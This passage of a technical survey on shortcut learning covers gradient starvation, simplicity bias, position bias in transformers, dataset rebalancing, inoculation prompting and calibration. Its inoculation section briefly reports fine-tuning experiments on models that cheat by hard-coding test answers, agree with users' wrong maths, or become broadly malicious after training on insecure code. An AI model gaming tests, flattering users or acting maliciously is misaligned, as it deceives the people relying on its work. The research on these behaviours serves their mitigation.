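In the worked example, the core feature's gradient falls from 0.5 at the first step to about 0.06 at the second, roughly an eighth of what it was. Each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, and for the ordinary examples this probability has fallen from 50% to about 1%. The ordinary examples' contribution therefore drops from 0.475 to 0.01, and the exceptions add 0.049.

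*Gradient starvation* is the name for this effect, which *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced. Once one feature handles most examples, they provide little gradient for learning any other. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define it by its effect on the finished model. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

where $s_1$ is the strength of feature 1 and $z_2^*$ is the trained model's response to feature 2. In words, making one feature stronger leaves the model relying less on the other. Their proof covers very wide networks, two labels and two features that occur together.

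They also show the effect in a small network with 500 hidden units and two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. After they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, which left the boundary very close to some points. Longer training and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not change this.

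Starvation is temporary in the logistic example. The exceptions now dominate the gradient, so the second step raises the core weight and lowers the shortcut weight, and with enough training the model relies on the core feature alone. If the shortcut matched the label every time, the model would not recover. The core and shortcut weights would keep growing in the ratio 1 to 3, and the shortcut would supply nine tenths of every score. The models that Mishra and colleagues trained on questions whose answer was always A were in a similar position, since choosing A was never wrong during training.

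### Why a perfect feature can still lose

Real models often keep a shortcut even when the training data contain exceptions to it and another feature that predicts the label perfectly. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain this by adding noise to a task much like the worked example. Each of their 1,000 training examples had a perfect core feature of size 1, a shortcut of size 10 that matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 random numbers unrelated to the label. They trained a linear model and tested it on data where the shortcut matched only 10% of the time. The model got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

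When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on the usual loss moves towards the solution with the smallest weights that give every example a *margin* (the score in favour of the right label) of at least 1. The core feature needs a weight of 1 to reach this margin, while a shortcut of size 10 needs only 0.1. The shortcut points to the wrong label on the exceptions, but the model can memorise these through their random features. The margin this adds on the exceptions grows in proportion to the number of random features $d$, while the disturbance to all other examples grows only as $\sqrt{d}$. With enough random features, a shortcut plus memorised exceptions therefore needs smaller weights than the true rule.

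In text, the random numbers might correspond to incidental wording. A model could judge most pairs of sentences by the word "not" and remember the exceptions by their unusual names or phrases. This is an analogy, because the theorem covers only linear models, although Puli and colleagues found the same failure in a small neural network. The theorem also requires that exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data.

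### Simple features and available features

The "size" of a feature in these examples stands for how easily a model can use it. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure this by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. One cut is enough if positive examples have high values of a feature and negative ones have low values, but six are needed if the two labels alternate in seven bands. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple rules like the first. For example, one cut on colour separates white swans from all bears except polar bears. Shape would separate those too, but it is harder to compute.

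Shah and colleagues found that the bias can be extreme. They gave small networks one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and many more complex, seven-band features that each predicted it perfectly. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the others and reached 100% accuracy, but those trained with it scored about 95% on new data, and scrambling all the perfect features did not change that score. Their accuracy on the training data was 98% or more, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not generalise, as the account by Puli and colleagues would suggest.

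Four larger image networks behaved similarly on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. The digit 0 always appeared with a car and the digit 1 with a truck, and the networks used only the digit. One of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

Simplicity bias doesn't explain the result of Puli and colleagues, because both features in their task require only a linear decision boundary. They add that simplicity bias describes what a network learns early but doesn't explain why it does not learn the better feature later.

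In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. They trained networks on artificial data with two features, varied predictivity and availability independently, and compared each network with the statistically best classifier, which makes some use of both features. The networks relied more on the more available feature than that classifier did, and when it was available enough, they preferred it even if the other feature was more predictive. Adding layers strengthened this bias. In an image task, making one object larger than another was enough to bias ResNet-18 towards the larger one.

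Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models are nearly unbiased. This is consistent with the logistic example, because they looked at models after training, while the example concerns the speed of the first steps. Neither of their features predicted the label perfectly, so no linear rule could classify everything correctly. In that case, there is a single best set of weights, and making a feature ten times larger makes its best weight ten times smaller. Puli and colleagues' linear model could fit its training data in many ways, so the preference for small weights favoured the larger feature.

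Availability may also explain why BERT and RoBERTa ignored a strongly predictive pattern that UNMASK found in MultiNLI. To use this pattern, a model had to notice one word in the premise together with another in the hypothesis, which is harder than picking up a single word such as "never". *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites findings that deep transformers typically learn such low-order interactions before higher-order ones. Alternatively, the pattern may have been too rare to learn.

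### How far the training theories reach

None of these proofs covers a modern language model. Shah and colleagues' theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer, and Hermann and colleagues tested small networks and ResNet-18. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. The lack of a definition is a bigger problem for text, where it is hard to say whether tone is simpler than topic.

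There is some evidence that transformers have a simplicity bias. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) derives this bias and lists features of text that are likely to be easy to learn, including particular phrases, sentence templates, style and topic. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes experiments with simple logical functions in which the bias was strong enough to stop transformers learning the right function from noisy data. This evidence comes from controlled tasks, so it makes simplicity bias a plausible explanation for shortcuts in large models but does not show how much of their behaviour it explains.

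The amount of training data also affects whether a model learns a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as compression, which minimises the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections it needs. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time needs about 0.29 bits of correction per example. If a perfect rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe, the shortcut gives the shorter total up to about 3,500 examples, and the perfect rule does beyond that. In the paper's experiments on a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. By this reasoning, more data should weaken an imperfect shortcut, but not one that never fails in training, because it needs no corrections.

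### Why masking favours early tokens

Position bias has an additional possible source, because a transformer treats positions unequally even before it has learned anything. A transformer is a stack of layers, and *attention* is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Every token receives a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{z_{ik}}},$$

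where $z_{ij}$ is a score for how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. The sum stops at $i$ because of the *causal mask*, which prevents a token from using later ones. Without it, a model learning to predict the next token could just look at the answer.

To see the effect in a prompt of three tokens, suppose every token attends equally to itself and all earlier ones. After one layer, the first token contains only itself, the second is half first and half second, and the third mixes all three equally. In the next layer, the third token again averages the three, but the second is now already half first. The table shows what percentage of the third token's content comes from each original token. In the last row, each layer also keeps half of the token's previous content, which is roughly what a *residual connection* does by adding a layer's input to its output.

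| Network | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Two layers | 61 | 28 | 11 |
| Three layers | 79 | 18 | 4 |
| Two layers with residual connections | 32 | 24 | 44 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the trend in the first three rows continues. In a network with only attention and a causal mask, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, even when attention depends on content. Positional encodings, which give a model the positions of tokens, can counteract this. One common kind lowers the attention score by $m$ for every token of distance. After $t$ layers, the most influential token is roughly $t/(e^m - 1)$ places back. With $m = 0.5$, this is about 15 places after 10 layers and 31 after 20, so depth still moves influence towards the start.

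However, their theory does not produce the U-shaped curve that Liu and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-Turbo, which has a second peak at the end. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. The U shape appeared only when the networks had positional encodings and the matching item in the training data was always first or last, so in these networks it came partly from the data.

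### Residual connections and the U shape

Two papers from 2026 add residual connections and recover the U shape. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives how much each position influences the final token in an untrained network. Before training, the relevance scores are close to zero, so attention is nearly uniform, as in the three-token example. For a long prompt and $H$ layers with masking but no residual connections, the influence at relative position $x$ is

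$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!},$$

where $x$ runs from 0 at the start of the prompt to 1 at the end. A value of 1 is an even share.

| Layers | $x = 0.01$ | $x = 0.1$ | $x = 0.5$ | $x = 0.9$ | Share of influence from the first tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 33% |
| 4 | 16.3 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.0002 | 80% |

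Residual connections add a spike in influence at the final token, because its own content can pass straight through every layer. If each of four layers keeps half of the previous content, this direct route accounts for $(1/2)^4$, or about 6%, of the total influence. The value in the middle, at $x = 0.5$, also rises from 0.06 to 0.57, but outside the last token, influence still falls steadily from start to end. The right-hand side of this U is a single token, so the formula alone would not give the last of 20 documents an advantage over the tenth.

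Chowdhury checked the formula on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters by measuring how much a small change at each position altered the final token's internal representation. The predicted and measured rankings of positions had a correlation of 0.99. Removing the positional encoding hardly changed the curve. After pretraining, the spike had spread over the last 10% to 15% of the prompt, and the gap between the most and least influential positions had grown from about 100-fold to 1,000-fold. The only other models Chowdhury tested were small versions of GPT-2.

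Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, studied ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured the balance between attention and residual connections in every layer instead of assuming it was fixed. They proved, under mild assumptions, that masking shifts influence towards early tokens, while stronger residual connections and positional encodings that favour nearby tokens shift it towards late ones. They then calculated how far, on average, influence would have to move along the prompt for the predicted distribution to match the measured one. The distance was 9% of the prompt's length, compared with 62% for the theory without residual connections.

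Herasimchyk and colleagues' prediction matched well even though, for models with one type of positional encoding, it ignored the content of the text completely. When they changed the strength of attention in six models, the theory correctly predicted which way influence would move in all 24 comparisons. Chowdhury objects that measuring the balance in trained models cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of learning. This objection does not apply to the basic U shape, which also appears in the untrained Qwen2 model, but Herasimchyk and colleagues provide the better evidence about large models.

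### Influence and accuracy

Both papers measure influence, not whether a model finds the right answer. Chowdhury says this explicitly but also describes retrieval from the middle as structurally difficult under standard training, which the influence curves cannot establish. In large current models, the position of an answer among documents makes only a small difference to how well the model finds it.

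Small gaps are compatible with a strong bias in influence because trained attention depends on content. In a prompt of 2,000 tokens, uniform attention gives each token 0.05%. If a trained model scores one relevant token 10 points above the rest, that token gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight of any other token, which is 92% of the attention, wherever it stands. Influence curves mostly hide such matches because they average over many texts. A model can also answer correctly with imperfect access to the relevant passage, as long as the right answer remains the most probable.

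*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a theoretical analysis of a one-layer transformer to show how training can produce this kind of matching. The model must copy a token. Each sequence contains a trigger followed by the token to copy, and ends with the same trigger. In the training data, the same number of irrelevant tokens, $\ell$, comes before each trigger. With $\ell = 5$, the sequence has 13 tokens and the answer is the seventh. The model can learn to find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it, or it can learn that the answer is always in the middle position. Both rules always give the right answer in training, but the positional rule fails when the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger differs from the number before the second.

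Which rule the model learns depends on how varied the gaps are across training sequences. Kawata and colleagues measure this by

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell},$$

where $q_\ell$ is the share of sequences with gap $\ell$. If all gaps are equal, $R$ is 1. If they are spread evenly from 10 to 19, it is about 0.14. They prove that the model learns to search by content when $R$ is low enough and uses the positional shortcut when it is too high. The proof simplifies training to one large step for each set of weights, and the model receives the identity of each preceding token ready-made. Still, it supports the idea that varied training data can overcome a preference for position, as can the changes to attention that some developers make.

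Architecture also explains some kinds of position bias better than others. The options of a multiple-choice question usually lie within a few dozen tokens of each other, so a theory about the start, middle and end of a long prompt does little to explain why a model prefers an option in one position over another. Architecture does not easily explain the effect of demonstration order either. Related models with a shared architecture should favour similar orders, but Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the orders that worked well for two sizes of GPT-3.

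## Changing the training data: filtering, rebalancing and rewriting

If a correlation in the training data causes a shortcut, a developer can try to weaken the correlation before training by deleting examples that follow the cue, giving more weight to those that break it, or writing new ones. Prevention matters because fixing a model later is unreliable. For example, retraining on shuffled answers fixed only some of the models that had learned to answer A. Most trials of these methods used models with under a billion parameters. Song and colleagues attribute this to the cost of fine-tuning large models and to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases older abilities.

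### Deleting examples that are too easy

Adversarial filtering removes the examples whose labels are easiest to predict, so nobody has to name the cue first. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested a version called AFLite on SNLI. It works as follows:

1. Train RoBERTa-large on a tenth of the data, use it to turn every other example into a list of numbers, and discard that tenth.
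2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the rest.
3. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were right. An example that the classifiers got right 18 times out of 20 scores 0.9.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores above a threshold, then return to step 2. Stop when few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

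Le Bras and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-large (under a billion parameters) on the filtered data and tested it on HANS. The table shows accuracy on pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

| Training data | Pairs | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 550,000 | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random subset | 182,000 | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| AFLite subset | 182,000 | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

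The filtered third of the data worked better than the whole, and far better than a random third. But a model would also score higher on these pairs if it simply answered "entailment" less often. On two other collections of difficult NLI questions, filtering changed accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction. In image recognition, the smaller dataset clearly lowered accuracy. On a set of unusual photographs, a network trained on the filtered images scored 10.4%, compared with 8.5% for a random subset of the same size and 20.6% for the full data.

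Filtering also makes a benchmark harder. With a stricter threshold, RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, while training on a random subset of the same size lowered it only to 88.3%. Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may delete questions that are easy for good reasons.

According to Song and colleagues, Kang and Choi (2023) use a more specific criterion, removing samples whose words have a high probability of occurring together and retraining the model on the rest. This is meant to prevent mistakes such as naming Istanbul as the capital of Turkey because the two names often appear together. But many pairs, such as Paris and France, occur together often partly because they appear in true statements, and the filter can remove those statements too.

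### Giving the exceptions more weight

Reweighting keeps all the examples but makes some count for more. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, first sorts the training data into groups by label and cue, such as "entailment with a negation word". It then minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_W \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i; W)\big),$$

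where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Entailments with a negation word are so rare in MultiNLI that a model could get every one of them wrong and lose only 0.7 points of overall accuracy. Under Group DRO, that group would dominate the training.

Just Train Twice does not require labels for the cue. It trains a first model briefly in the ordinary way and uses the examples that model gets wrong as a rough list of the exceptions. It then trains a second model on the same data, counting each of those examples several times.

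The logistic model used earlier to explain gradient descent can illustrate the effect of the example weights. Its shortcut has size 3 and matches the label in 95 of 100 examples, while its core feature has size 1 and always matches. Suppose the first model gets exactly the five exceptions wrong. If each exception then counts $\lambda$ times, the weighted share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label is $95/(95+5\lambda)$.

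| Weight of each exception | Weighted share that follows the shortcut | First gradient, shortcut | First gradient, core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.35 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 79% | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 66% | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 19 | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |

At a weight of 5, the model still learns the shortcut first. At 10, it learns the core feature slightly faster than the shortcut, and at 19 the shortcut no longer predicts the label. In real data, the first model's mistakes would also include mislabelled examples, which the second model would give extra weight.

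Reweighting has a further weakness in models large enough to fit all their training data. The margin requirement that Puli and colleagues describe for linear models stays the same however much weight an example gets, so reweighting changes the early steps of training but not the solution it reaches. Deleting examples changes the requirement itself. This is consistent with a 2020 study, cited by Le Bras and colleagues, that recommends removing examples from large groups rather than giving more weight to small ones.

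### Editing examples until the label changes

When a dataset has too few examples that break a spurious correlation, people can write more. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One edit changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Another turned a "thoroughly captivating" thriller into a "thoroughly mind numbing" one. Both versions of that review contain the word "thriller", so it appears once with each label and predicts neither. A revision took about five minutes, and the whole project, which also covered SNLI, cost about $10,800.

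The table shows the accuracy of a Bi-LSTM, a small network of a type older than the transformer, after training on each set of reviews.

| Training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| Edited | 62.5 | 89.1 |
| Both | 81.7 | 92.0 |

The model trained on the original reviews did little better than chance on the edited ones, which suggests that it relied heavily on words the editors had left unchanged. However, the model trained only on edited reviews did badly on the originals, so the edits must have patterns of their own. Some of the 92.0% may therefore come from learning those patterns. Combining the two sets gained only 2.4 points on the original reviews, and it also doubled the training data.

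The SNLI results are clearer. A Bi-LSTM that saw only the hypotheses classified 69% of the original pairs correctly, but it did little better than guessing after training on hypotheses from the combined data, because the edits had removed most of the clues to the label in the hypothesis alone. When trained only on the original pairs, BERT, which also has under a billion parameters, was more than 30 points less accurate on pairs with edited premises. Training on both sets improved its accuracy on every test set.

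### Letting a language model write the counterexamples

Concept shortcuts are harder to balance than single words, because texts on the same topic may use quite different vocabulary. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, measured how much such a concept sways a classifier. With two labels, their measure is

$$\text{bias} = (a^{+}_{c} - a^{+}_{\text{no }c}) - (a^{-}_{c} - a^{-}_{\text{no }c}),$$

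where $a^{+}_{c}$ is the accuracy on positive texts that mention concept $c$, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If mentioning music raises accuracy on positive reviews from 90% to 95% and lowers it on negative ones from 90% to 83%, the bias is 12 points. Overall accuracy would hardly register this, because the gain and the loss largely cancel out.

They compared three remedies on DistilBERT, another model with under a billion parameters. The first, downsampling, deletes reviews until each concept appears equally often with each label. The second has ChatGPT add the concept to reviews with the rarer label. Given a complaint about a zoo, ChatGPT inserted a sentence about a small cafe with limited choices and left the rest unchanged. The third masks the ten words most closely associated with the concept.

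| Concept | Original data | Downsampling | Added counterexamples | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, in film reviews | 12.07 | 7.71 | 4.05 | 8.28 |
| Style, in shoe reviews | 11.56 | 9.79 | 9.16 | 10.29 |
| Colour, in shoe reviews | 1.38 | 2.54 | 2.06 | 5.94 |
| Mean size over eight concepts | 4.90 | 3.43 | 2.74 | 4.41 |

Adding counterexamples worked best on average and raised accuracy on texts that mention the concept from 79.2% to 80.4%. Downsampling lowered that accuracy for four of the eight concepts because it discards data. Masking helped least, which is expected if the model had learned the concept and not just a few words. Zhou and colleagues chose these eight concepts because the original model showed a bias of more than 1 point on them, so retraining would probably reduce the average bias by chance alone. Masking's half-point improvement is therefore hard to interpret,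 but the improvement for music is too large to dismiss as chance.

They report similar patterns for Llama-2-7B. Balancing the demonstrations in a prompt reduced GPT-3.5's bias much less. On style, its bias was 11.58 with balanced demonstrations and 12.56 with skewed ones.

### Replacing names with letters

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, remove the misleading content from the examples. GPT-4o-mini finds the events in a question, such as "husbands set the alarm", and a program replaces each with a random capital letter. The model trains on the converted examples, so it cannot connect an answer with alarms or husbands. Test questions go through the same conversion.

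Gui and Ji fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from stated rules. They tested the fine-tuned models on ordinary puzzles, puzzles with events swapped to contradict common sense, and puzzles with meaningless names. The models answered only yes or no.

| Training | Ordinary | Swapped | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, original text | 99.75 | 61.50 | 71.25 |
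| 100 examples, letters | 89.00 | 83.75 | 88.75 |
| 90% of the data, original text | 100.00 | 58.00 | 77.25 |
| 90% of the data, letters | 99.25 | 91.50 | 95.50 |

Using letters helped with the swapped puzzles, but using far more of the original text didn't. Gui and Ji describe the performance drop on ordinary questions as consistently within 3%. That holds when the model trains on most of the data, but with 100 examples the drop was almost 11 points. The method also relies on a second, stronger model to convert every test question, so the results don't come from the 3-billion-parameter model alone.

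On CLADDER, the benchmark of cause-and-effect questions, the letters helped when training used 100 examples. With 90% of the data and written reasoning, the two kinds of training gave nearly equal results. The letters do not hide the surface features that Clarke and colleagues' random forest used, so high CLADDER scores after this training may still depend on shortcuts.

### Can a dataset be balanced enough?

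Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing always removes either too little or too much. Their "very good" and "not bad" example shows that balancing single words leaves two-word cues in place. They illustrate the opposite problem with the exclusive-or function, which returns 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Each input is already balanced, because 0 and 1 each occur equally often with both answers, so only the pair determines the answer. Balancing the pairs too would mean adding each one again with the opposite answer, which would leave nothing to learn. Similarly, if the longest text in a dataset has $n$ words, balancing every combination of up to $n$ words removes all the information about the label.

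Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that the effort is worthwhile. The best model score on HellaSwag, a benchmark built using adversarial filtering, rose from 47% to 93% within a year or two. They see an arms race in which larger models find ever subtler correlations. The scores alone don't prove this, because the models may have become better at the task.

Their objection that balancing removes reasonable defaults applies to facts as well as common sense. A question about the US president is usually about the current one, and a reader needs that default when the text gives no date. They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as linking a profession to one gender, where the default does harm.

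Defenders of balancing can answer that it doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept this themselves, citing the better generalisation that AFLite produced. Kaushik and colleagues' edits also show that a developer can choose which correlations to remove. Words of praise remain correlated with positive reviews, and only the words the editors left unchanged lose their correlation with the label. This method still depends on people knowing which features of a text should determine its label.

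A common criticism is that developers can balance only the correlations they know about. AFLite partly addresses this because it needs no list of cues, but it removes only the cues its own model can detect. RoBERTa still scored 78.9% on SNLI filtered with features from an older, weaker model, compared with 62.6% on SNLI filtered with RoBERTa's own features.

Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather train models on richer contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, and let them decline to answer. In their test, RoBERTa-large labeled the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as "positive" with 99.99% confidence, though it could be praise or complaint. They also propose replacing large-scale fine-tuning with a few demonstrations or none. Later evidence is discouraging for this last proposal, because models pick up cues from as few as four demonstrations and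 have label preferences before they see any.

### Asking for the shortcut during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the correlation in the training data but changes the training prompts to explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour. The prompts used after training do not ask for it. Two groups published the idea in October 2025. The method is partly data-centric and partly prompt-centric, because it edits the training data but changes only the prompts.

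*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method by training Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance were always rated 3 or 4, and all others were rated 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this correlation, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. For the inoculated models, the training prompts included an added sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

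When tested without that sentence, the best inoculated model recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Even the worst of the six inoculation prompts worked much better than training normally and adding a corrective instruction at test time. Sentences about food or shoe size helped far less, so the prompt has to describe the actual correlation.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed in a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* that the effect can be selective. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This resembles gradient starvation, in which examples that a model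 already handles well contribute little to further learning.

Wichers and colleagues express a similar idea in a rough formula:

$$\text{change in default behaviour} = k\,(T^{*} - T_{s}).$$

Here $T^{*}$ is how strongly the training responses show the behaviour, $T_s$ is how strongly the untrained model shows it when given the inoculation prompt, and $k$ is how fully the change from training carries over when that prompt is absent. Suppose $T^{*}$ is 90 on a 100-point scale and $k$ is 1. If the prompt elicits the behaviour at 80 before training, training adds only 10 points, but if the prompt elicits it at 5, training adds 85.

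The formula implies that developers can choose a prompt by testing it on the model before training. In the restaurant experiment, how strongly a prompt elicited the shortcut had a correlation of 0.90 with how well that prompt inoculated against the shortcut. In three other experiments, on cheating in code, flattery and toxic replies, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69. These figures include neutral and irrelevant prompts, so they partly reflect the easy distinction between prompts that mention the behaviour and prompts that don't.

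Small changes in a prompt's wording could weaken the effect. Gemma 2B, trained on conversations in which the user's maths was always right, learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. When Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, prompts that mentioned malice almost completely prevented the model from becoming broadly malicious, while prompts that mentioned only being evil worked less well.

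The method can also suppress traits the developer wants. In one of Wichers and colleagues' tests, the training responses were both playful and empathetic, and inoculating against playfulness stopped the model from learning empathy too. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) addresses this by leaving some clean examples without the inoculation prompt.

Unlike filtering, inoculation can work when every training example is bad. Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B entirely on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. Anthropic has since used inoculation in training much larger models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). That paper also cites a finding that inoculation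 gives only partial protection against such cheating in reinforcement learning.

An inoculated model can still produce the unwanted behaviour. Llama 3 8B relied on ambiance more after inoculation than after ordinary training if the test prompt again described the correlation. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found in Qwen2.5 models that a prompt was more likely to revive a suppressed behaviour if it produced an internal state similar to the one during training. The trigger can itself be a kind of token bias. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special token to mark the unwanted behaviour in training, and prompts that negated the instruction containing that token often still revived the behaviour.

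## Correcting answer probabilities: calibration methods

Calibration corrects a model's answer probabilities without changing its weights, so it can help someone who has to use a finished model and cannot change the training data. Zhao and colleagues compare this to zeroing a scale before weighing something. Correcting a label bias does not guarantee that the model is calibrated in the statistical sense, which would mean, for example, that it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

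### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues' method, contextual calibration, has four steps:

1. Take the usual prompt, with its instructions and demonstrations, and put "N/A" where the new text would go.
2. Read off the probability of each label name.
3. Run the same prompt with the real text, and divide each label's probability by its "N/A" value.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and choose the largest.

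As a formula,

$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x, C)\,/\,p(y \mid \text{N/A}, C)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, C)\,/\,p(y' \mid \text{N/A}, C)},$$

where $C$ is the rest of the prompt. Suppose "N/A" gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3, and a review gives 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing gives $0.6/0.7 \approx 0.86$ and $0.4/0.3 \approx 1.33$, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes from positive to negative. With two labels, the correction simply moves the threshold, so that the model now has to give "positive" more than 0.7 instead of more than 0.5.

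Accuracy after correction depends somewhat on which meaningless input is used. On one set of film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from "N/A", an empty string and a mask placeholder, and got 79.0%. The table shows how correction affected the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model.

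| Task | No demonstrations | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 43.9 → 73.9 | 79.1 → 84.3 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 22.0 → 59.7 | 82.3 → 86.9 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 71.6 → 75.8 | 95.6 → 95.3 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 57.8 → 57.8 | 66.2 → 65.5 |

The correction helped most where the model performed poorly. With eight demonstrations, it slightly lowered two of the scores, but smaller models still gained. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy on the film reviews rose from 54.0% to 82.0%. On AG News, the method was nearly as accurate as a correction fitted to labelled data, although it used no labels.

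### Random words from the task

An "N/A" prompt contains none of the task's vocabulary, so it can't reveal a bias that the vocabulary causes. For domain-context calibration, Fei and colleagues replace "N/A" with random words from the task's own unlabelled texts. They draw as many words as an average text contains, repeat this 20 times and average the label probabilities. If the model gives "hate" an average probability of 0.95 on random words from a set of tweets, a tweet counts as hateful only when the model gives "hate" a probability above 0.95.

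The table shows average scores out of 100 on three tweet datasets.

| Model | Demonstrations | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 8 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

Contextual calibration made four of the five scores worse, two of them drastically. Fei and colleagues picked these datasets because their vocabulary biases GPT-J strongly, so the gains from domain-context calibration are larger here than they would be on most tasks. Fei and colleagues report an average improvement of 20% for GPT-J on 24 datasets and 18% for GPT-3 on some of those datasets.

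Some of the gain did not depend on the task's vocabulary. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word helped GPT-J, and using more words helped further. Neutral label names are another way to avoid the bias, but they remove information the model could use. On the hate-speech tweets, GPT-J did better with "neutral" and "hate" after correction than with "X" and "Y".

### Options that differ in every question

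One set of "N/A" probabilities is enough when the labels are always the same, but many multiple-choice questions have their own options. Holtzman and colleagues therefore correct each option separately, with a score based on pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}.$$

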